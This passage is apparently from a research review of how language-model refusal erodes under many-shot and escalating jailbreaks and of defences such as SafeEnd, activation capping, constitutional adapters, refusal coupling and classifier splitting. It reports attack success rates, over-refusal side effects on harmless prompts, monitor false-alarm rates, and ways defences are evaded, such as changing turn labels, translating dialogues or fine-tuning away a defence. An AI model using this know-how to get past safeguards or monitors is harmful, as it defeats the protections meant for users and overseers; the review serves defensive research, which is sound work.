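The *Door-in-the-Face* experiment avoids this problem by making the same request with and without an earlier refusal. It asked nine commercial models for a negative opinion about a type of institution. Claude Opus 5 gave one 29.3% of the time when asked directly, and 65.8% of the time after refusing a more extreme version of the request. An earlier refusal lowered compliance from 58.8% to 43.3% in GPT-5.6 Sol and from 24.7% to 1.7% in Gemini 3.1 Pro. A refusal can therefore make the next refusal more or less likely,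 depending on the model. The increase in compliance doesn't seem to extend to most requests, because no model complied significantly more often when the researchers tested it on public benchmark requests it had refused.

A model should sometimes reverse a refusal. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) tests whether models that have refused a harmless request become more helpful after the user explains what they meant. The result depended heavily on what the user wrote, and some models became more helpful but disproportionately less safe.

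Restoring a request's original meaning may not fully restore refusal. Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Question, Then Affirm*, tested this within single messages to Qwen3.5-VL-27B. They wrote 108 requests in three forms, with a claim stated outright, turned into a question, or turned into a question and then affirmed with "Yes". The model refused 29.6% of the statements, 8.3% of the questions and 19.4% of the affirmed questions. Affirming the claim restored about half of the refusals that the question form had removed.

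In 13 cases, the model refused the statement but neither of the other forms. In all 13, its answer to the affirmed question still endorsed the original claim. The researchers then replaced the layer 52 activations at the last 21 tokens of the affirmed question with those from the statement, and refusal returned in 12 cases. The remaining internal difference therefore affected whether the model refused, although one would expect a model given the statement's activations to act much as if it had read the statement.

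The statement and the affirmed question are also worded differently, so this isn't a strict test of whether the path matters. A strict test would repeat the same harmful request throughout a conversation, adding turns of pressure until the model complied, then harmless turns until it refused again. The researchers would make each request in a separate copy of the conversation so that earlier trials didn't affect later ones. If refusal disappeared after 6 turns of pressure but took 12 harmless turns to return, the path back would be longer. Chen and colleagues suggest that the path back is short in many-shot prompts, where they say a single example of refusal can offset many harmful ones.

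### What a monitor could gain

A monitor can give early warning only if something it measures changes before the behaviour does. In the worked example, an alarm set at log odds of −2 would go off after 16 examples, 20 examples before the crossover. If a single message took the log odds from −6 to above 0, the alarm would go off only once the model was about to comply. The monitor could still block the answer, because the model computes the activations at the end of the prompt before it writes the first word of the reply. A many-shot prompt also leaves no time for early warning, because its examples arrive all at once.

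Li and colleagues turned one of their survival models into a monitor that estimates the risk of failure within the next two turns from the conversation's text, not the language model's activations. Of the 88 test conversations that failed, it gave a warning beforehand in 76%, with a median lead of two turns. It also raised a false alarm in 19% of the 52 conversations that didn't fail. A simpler monitor that reacted only to changes in meaning did worse, warning before 62% of failures and raising false alarms in 32% of the other conversations.

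False alarms would be a much bigger problem if failures were rare. If 1 in 100 conversations failed, the monitor would correctly flag 76 out of 10,000 conversations and wrongly flag about 1,880, so only about 4% of its alarms would be correct. The researchers also tested the monitor only on past conversations. If the summaries it used included later turns, its warnings relied on information that wouldn't be available in live use.

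*Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026) tries to predict the tipping point from a model's internal vectors. It represents desirable and undesirable output by vectors $B$ and $D$, each based on six phrases. When desirable output is favoured at first, the formula predicts that the output will later become undesirable if $B \cdot (D - B)$ is positive, and will stay desirable if it is negative. For example, if $B = (2, 0)$, the product is 2 for $D = (3, 1)$, which predicts a tip, and −2 for $D = (1, 3)$, which predicts none.

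The method repeats the forecast after each turn. In one test, the output tipped at the fifth step for 40 of 50 random seeds. This shows that tipping can be regular. However, the single-turn tests used models of 124 million to 12 billion parameters, and their steps were steps of generated text, which are quite different from turns in an escalating attack.

Husieva and Alvarez found that, during multi-turn attacks, harmfulness was easier to detect than their proxy for refusal. An activation monitor that tracks harmfulness might therefore warn even when the refusal signal is weak, but nobody has shown how many turns of warning it would give.

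A monitor that reads only the last token of a request could overstate how much refusal has been lost, because the signal may still be strong at earlier tokens. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, copied activations from harmful requests into matching harmless ones to find where they triggered a refusal. In 40 pairs of requests, the effect was strongest in the middle layers at the tokens just after the harmful word, and weaker at the last token.

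Unlike a gibberish suffix added after the request, many-shot and escalation jailbreaks can change those earlier activations, because their context comes before the final request.

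## What defences built on these views achieve

Each view suggests a way to restore refusal. If harmful examples outweigh a model's bias towards refusing, a defender can add evidence that favours refusal. If the model has stopped acting as the assistant, a defender can keep its activations close to those typical of the assistant. A successful defence supports the view behind it only if it should have failed under the other views, and several of the defences below should help under more than one view.

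### Early attempts against many-shot attacks

Anthropic's researchers published the many-shot attack in 2024 and reported how their own defences against it had fared. A shorter context window would stop the attack completely, but users would lose the benefits of long inputs. Ordinary safety training moved only the starting point of the power law. The researchers then trained models specifically to respond harmlessly to many-shot prompts, but this too only delayed the harmful answers, which returned once the prompt was long enough.

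The power law shows how long such a delay can be. Suppose the negative log-probability of a harmful answer is $8n^{-0.5}$ after $n$ examples, so the attacker needs 64 examples to lower it to 1. If training doubles the coefficient to 16, the attacker needs 256 examples. If training instead halves the exponent to −0.25, the attacker needs 4,096. An exponent of zero would stop the attack at any length, but none of the training the researchers tried brought the exponent close to zero.

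Changing the prompt before the model read it worked better, in one case reducing the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. Maginative's *Anthropic Shares Research on Technique to Exploit Long Context Windows* reports that Anthropic's researchers placed a warning before the user's prompt, telling Claude 2.0 that the question might be a trick, and a similar one after it. They cautioned that such changes could make the model less useful. These results are for a model from 2023, but a more recent defence also adds text after the user's request.

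### One refusal after the request

Chen and colleagues designed this defence, SafeEnd, from their theory that harmful examples act like temporary fine-tuning. If each harmful example pushes the activations one way, an example of refusal should push them back. SafeEnd therefore adds one harmful question and a refusal to the end of every prompt. The pair is always the same, and the defender doesn't need access to the model's weights. The researchers tested it on HarmBench requests with 32-example many-shot prompts and two kinds of escalation attack:

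| Model | Many-shot | Crescendo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% → 4.2% | 77.0% → 0% | 60.0% → 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.5% → 3.5% | 48.8% → 0% | 42.0% → 0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% → 4.5% | 46.0% → 0% | 89.3% → 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% → 4.2% | 57.0% → 0% | 36.4% → 0% |

The defence had small side effects. Llama's score on GSM8K fell from 78.1% to 77.8%, and its refusal rate on harmless prompts from XSTest rose from 9.0% to 9.2%. With up to 256 harmful examples, the attack's success rate never exceeded 4.2% on Llama or 3.5% on Qwen.

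These are the best results of any defence in this section, but they don't fit the theory well. Chen and colleagues describe the total change in the request's activation as a sum:

$$\Delta Z(x) \approx \Delta Z_{\text{harm}}(x) + \Delta Z_{\text{safe}}(x)$$

The first term is the drift that the harmful examples cause, and the second is the correction from the refusal. The second term is zero at the request's tokens, because the refusal comes later and a token can't attend to later tokens. Any drift the examples caused at those tokens is therefore still present when the model refuses.

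The refusal can change only the processing after the request, up to the last token of the prompt, where activations mainly reflect refusal. SafeEnd may therefore restore refusal without changing how the model represents the request, which would fit the fourth view.

The effect of position also counts against the theory. On Llama, the many-shot attack succeeded 58.0% of the time with the refusal at the start of the context, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it at the end. The researchers' approximation sums the examples' contributions, so their order shouldn't matter. It also doesn't explain why one refusal at the end offsets 256 harmful examples about as well as it offsets 32. The researchers suggest that a refusal produces a much larger gradient than a harmful answer, but their reported experiments don't measure this. The simple Bayesian accounts in the first view also ignore order,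 so they have the same problem. A model that gives extra weight to the most recent example would explain both results.

The low rate of needless refusals suggests that the model doesn't simply copy the refusal it has just read. However, XSTest consists of single prompts with no attack before them. After a many-shot attack, the model might refuse whatever the last question is, because the context is full of harmful dialogues. Researchers could check this by following the harmful examples with a harmless question and the same refusal.

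SafeEnd reduced the success rate of both escalation attacks to exactly 0% on all four models, and did so again on a second set of requests. These results also need checking, because Llama Guard 3, the classifier that scored the replies for harmful content, would count a reply as safe if the model ignored the user's request and responded to the added exchange instead. Reading a sample of the replies would show how often this happened.

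### Keeping activations near the assistant

The fifth view suggests changing the activations directly. Lu and colleagues call their method activation capping. At each chosen layer, it replaces the activation $h$ as follows:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $v$ is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is the lowest score the method allows on it. For example, if $v = (1, 0)$ and $\tau = 4$, an activation of (2, 5) becomes (4, 5), while (6, 5) stays the same. Ordinary steering would push both activations by the same amount, but capping changes an activation only when its score is below $\tau$, which means it is too far from the assistant.

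To choose $\tau$, the researchers looked at how the responses they had used to find the axis, including both role-play and default answers, were distributed along it. Setting $\tau$ at the 25th percentile gave the best balance between safety and ability. They say the average assistant response lies at about this point, which is hard to reconcile with the assistant's place at the top end of the axis unless they count percentiles from that end. The direction of counting matters because a cap that only a quarter of responses fall below is much looser than one that three quarters fall below.

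Capping a single layer had little useful effect. The best settings capped 8 layers in Qwen 3 32B (46 to 53 of 64) and 16 in Llama 3.3 70B (56 to 71 of 80). These settings cut harmful answers to the 1,100 persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. Those jailbreaks had succeeded at least 65.3% of the time, so a 60% cut still leaves a success rate of at least 26%.

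Lu and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and thresholds, and seem to have chosen the best one using the same prompts and benchmarks they report results on. This tends to make a method look better than it would on new prompts. None of the four benchmarks measures needless refusals or harmless role-play. If capping works by keeping the model in character as the assistant, users who want help rehearsing a scene with a villain might be the first to notice worse responses.

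The researchers also replayed four conversations with capping switched on. In the information broker conversation, Qwen still accepted the role, but it refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. In another, a distressed user told Llama they wanted to leave the world behind. The uncapped model endorsed the idea, while the capped one recognised signs of serious distress. The first case complicates the fifth view, because the model could play the broker while its activations stayed in the assistant's range. The axis may therefore measure how fully the model adopts a character's aims rather than whether it plays a character.

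Capping relies on a fixed direction, but Lampinen and colleagues found a direction whose steering effect reversed over a conversation. No such reversal occurred in these four conversations, though four are too few to rule it out.

### System prompts fade, but changes at every token don't

Developers often try to keep a model in character with a system prompt at the start of the context. In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) tested how well such a prompt works when a lot of text follows it. They put varying amounts of text from Project Gutenberg's free books between the system prompt and a jailbreak, and ran the tests mainly on Qwen 3.5 4B.

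With little or no added text, a system prompt about safety protected the model about as well as changing its activations or weights. As the researchers added text, the protection shrank, and eventually the model did worse than with the same text and no system prompt. Defences that act on every token kept working at all lengths tested. SafeEnd's refusal likewise did little when placed at the start of the context, although Chen and colleagues filled their many-shot prompts with harmful dialogues rather than books.

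Lowet and Kurzeja attribute the fading to declining attention to the system prompt. This resembles the sixth view, except that the text losing attention is the defender's instruction instead of the harmful request. Dilution can't be the whole explanation, though, because a system prompt that received no attention should leave the model no worse off than having none. Also, three quarters of this model's layers use linear attention, which compresses earlier text into a fixed-size memory, so the argument that attention weights must add up to 1 applies directly only to the remaining quarter.

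The researchers propose a defence called a constitutional adapter, a small change to a model's weights or activations that they train separately and can switch on when needed. They used Claude Opus 5 to write about 18,000 documents based on Claude's constitution, which sets out the values the model should have. Some were conversations in which an AI gives advice on a difficult situation, and others were stories about an AI character. None contained a jailbreak or a harmful request. They produced a control set in the same way from a handbook on careful work that does not cover values.

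They trained one adapter on each set and subtracted the control from the other. If $B_C A_C$ is the change to a weight matrix $W$ from the first set and $B_K A_K$ the change from the control, the defended model uses

$$W + \alpha\,(B_C A_C - B_K A_K)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Suppose the first set raises a certain weight by 5 and the control raises it by 3. The 3 probably reflects the style of the documents, so the subtraction keeps only the remaining 2. The control also turned out to do harm of its own. Models with the control adapter were easier to jailbreak, although its documents were entirely harmless.

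The second kind of adapter changes activations. At each layer it adds a learned vector $v$, by an amount that depends on the activation:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot h + b)\,v$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the adapter does nothing at tokens where $w \cdot h + b$ is negative. Activation capping is a special case of this formula, with $w = -v$, $b = \tau$ and $\alpha = 1$. Lu and colleagues chose these values from the positions of different characters, whereas here training sets them. For this kind of adapter, the researchers subtract the vector that the control would add.

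Adapters trained on the constitution raised the share of Crescendo and ActorAttack attacks that the model resisted by about 15 percentage points, and subtracting the control increased the gain to about 30 points. System prompts helped much less, and steering along an ordinary refusal direction at every token achieved less than a third of the subtracted adapters' gain.

That last result bears on the dispute over content and length. Refusal steering kept its effect when the researchers added long passages from books, but it was weak against escalating conversations, so something about the conversations other than their length must have weakened it. The refusal direction, which the researchers found with single prompts, may no longer have the same effect late in an escalating conversation. Or the attacker's messages may look harmless enough that a modest push towards refusal isn't sufficient.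 The vectors that the adapters learned were at right angles to the refusal direction, so they weren't simply a better version of it.

The adapters had larger side effects than SafeEnd did in its own tests. At normal strength, refusals of harmless requests rose by 10 to 18 percentage points, about the same as with refusal steering. Scores for coding and tool use fell, while those for general knowledge and maths hardly changed. A provider could lower $\alpha$ for most users and raise it for a suspicious conversation, which isn't possible with a system prompt. In three other models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, the benefits were generally smaller and less consistent.

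### Linking harmfulness to refusal

The fourth view suggests training a model to link harmfulness more strongly to refusal. *HARC* describes a method that does this by fine-tuning. For a harmful prompt, let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine similarity between the activation at the request's last token and the harmfulness direction, and let $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the corresponding value for refusal at the last template token. The training minimises

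$$\max(0,\ m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\ m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

so that both values rise to at least $m$. If $m$ is 0.5 and a prompt has values of 0.6 for harm and 0.1 for refusal, the loss is 0.4, all of it from refusal. For harmless prompts, the training pushes both values down to zero or below. It applies the same rules to the first 32 tokens of the answer, in case the harm only becomes visible there. Other terms teach the model to write refusals and keep its answers to harmless prompts close to the original model's.

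The researchers compared this coupling method with several others. One was ordinary fine-tuning on the same prompts and refusals, and another was RepBend, which also reshapes activations during training. Each cell below gives the result for Llama 3.1 8B and then for Qwen 2.5 7B:

| Defence | Average attack success | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Average ability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0%, 63.2% | 10.9%, 9.1% | 66.8, 71.4 |
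| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7%, 25.7% | 23.9%, 33.9% | 64.7, 63.0 |
| Circuit breakers | 12.0%, 50.9% | 11.3%, 5.7% | 66.6, 70.1 |
| RepBend | 7.8%, 1.9% | 87.8%, 100% | 55.1, 46.2 |
| Coupling | 9.2%, 13.3% | 3.5%, 2.6% | 67.0, 71.7 |

Attack success alone is a poor measure of a defence. RepBend stopped nearly every attack on Qwen but also made the model refuse every harmless prompt in the test. Coupling lowered both attack success and needless refusals on XSTest, but on a second test of needless refusal, Llama's rate rose slightly, from 7.4% to 8.1%.

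The pattern across attacks fits the fourth view. Coupling can only strengthen a harm signal that the model already has. On Llama, coupling cut PAIR's success rate from 47.0% to 6.0%. CodeAttack had left little harm signal in the request, and its success rate fell only from 35.0% to 29.0%. After training, the model's internal states for CodeAttack prompts still lay among those for harmless prompts. The pattern was weaker in Llama 3.1 70B, where CodeAttack's success rate fell from 68.8% to 24.2%.

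However, the loss doesn't require refusal to depend on harmfulness. It trains two values to rise on the same prompts, which a model could do by learning two separate responses. The two directions did become more similar in the trained layers, which is some evidence of a real link. The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning doesn't show whether the link is real, because that method also lacked the term that preserves the model's harmless answers. This term alone could explain some of the difference in needless refusals.

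None of the four attacks in this comparison was a many-shot prompt or a Crescendo conversation. Chen and colleagues tested MTSA and MUSE, two methods that fine-tune a model on multi-turn attacks, against both. On Llama, Crescendo's success rate fell from 77.0% to 34.5% with MTSA and 31.0% with MUSE, and that of many-shot prompts fell from 63.5% to 28.0% and 25.0%, respectively. MUSE also raised refusals of harmless XSTest prompts from 9.0% to 28.0%. X-Boundary, the version of circuit breakers retrained on multi-turn dialogues, similarly increased needless refusals. Coupling's low rate of such refusals might therefore rise if researchers retrained it on conversations.

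### Cutting long texts into pieces

A safety classifier that misses a harmful passage because harmless text surrounds it can be shown less text at a time. *LongGuard* tests this on six classifiers. It splits a text into pieces of 64 to 512 words, runs the classifier on each piece and flags the whole text if the classifier judges any piece unsafe. An alternative that uses less compute keeps the text whole and sharpens attention in the heads that best pick out harmful passages.

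The researchers used 70% of their texts to choose settings for each classifier and text length, then tested those settings on the rest. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of unsafe texts that a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The average F1 rose from 64.9 to 82.0 with splitting and to 76.4 with sharpening. The sixth view predicts both gains, but splitting also shortens the input, which helps somewhat even without dilution.

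Splitting caught all 320 many-shot prompts. The unmodified classifiers caught 73.6%, or 86.2% without YuFeng-XGuard, which imitated the examples. A piece of a many-shot prompt usually contains a harmful dialogue, so a classifier can flag it without detecting the final request. Sharpening raised the six-classifier average by only 6 points, and more than half of that came from YuFeng-XGuard. Restoring attention therefore did little for the other five, as expected when prompts contain so little harmless filler.

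Every prompt in this test was an attack, so it can't show how many harmless prompts the classifiers would flag. Splitting increases the risk of false alarms. A 32,000-word text split into 256-word pieces has 125 pieces. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pieces, independently of each other, it would flag about 70% of harmless texts of that length. The rise in F1 on texts that included safe passages suggests that the problem wasn't this severe in practice. But splitting slightly lowered the score of one classifier, PolyGuard, on both sets of long model outputs.

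Splitting would probably do less against an escalating conversation. In the Crescendo example about the Winter War, the harm lies partly in where the questions lead, and a single piece of the conversation might contain only history. *LongGuard* doesn't test escalating conversations. Both of its remedies apply to classifiers separate from the chat model, so they don't show whether a chat model would refuse more often if it attended more closely to a request.

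### Attackers who adapt

Success against a fixed set of prompts is weak evidence that a defence will stop a determined attacker, as the failure of circuit breakers against Crescendo showed. Such an attacker may adjust each message to the model's replies, design an attack around a defence they know about, or change the weights.

Constitutional adapters have the clearest results against the first kind of attacker. Lowet and Kurzeja measured the gain of about 30 points against Crescendo and ActorAttack conversations conducted by another language model. The adapters that subtract the control also did better than system prompts against PAIR's repeated rewriting. The researchers didn't test an attacker who optimises prompts against the adapter.

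SafeEnd's results may also belong here, since Crescendo and X-Teaming normally adapt to the model's replies. That depends on whether the attacking model interacted with the defended model or the researchers added the refusal to recorded conversations. The main experiments don't test an attack designed around the added refusal, which an attacker could easily plan for because it is the same in every prompt.

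Lu and colleagues tested capping on a fixed set of persona prompts and on conversations in which the user's messages stayed the same whatever the capped model said. A real user who received a harmless answer might have tried something else. *LongGuard* likewise uses attacks that were not designed to get past splitting or sharpening.

A defence that relies on the form of an attack can fail when that form changes. For example, a filter could look for the repeated labels that mark the user's and assistant's turns in a many-shot prompt. Anthropic's researchers changed those labels and, separately, translated the dialogues into another language. Both changes moved the starting point of the power law but left its slope about the same, so a filter that blocked only the usual format wouldn't stop the attack.

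The researchers who developed coupling describe their attacks as static and leave attacks aimed at the method to future work. They did test an attacker who can change the weights, and fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples undid the defence. They suggest that the defence is easy to reverse because it changes so little of the model.
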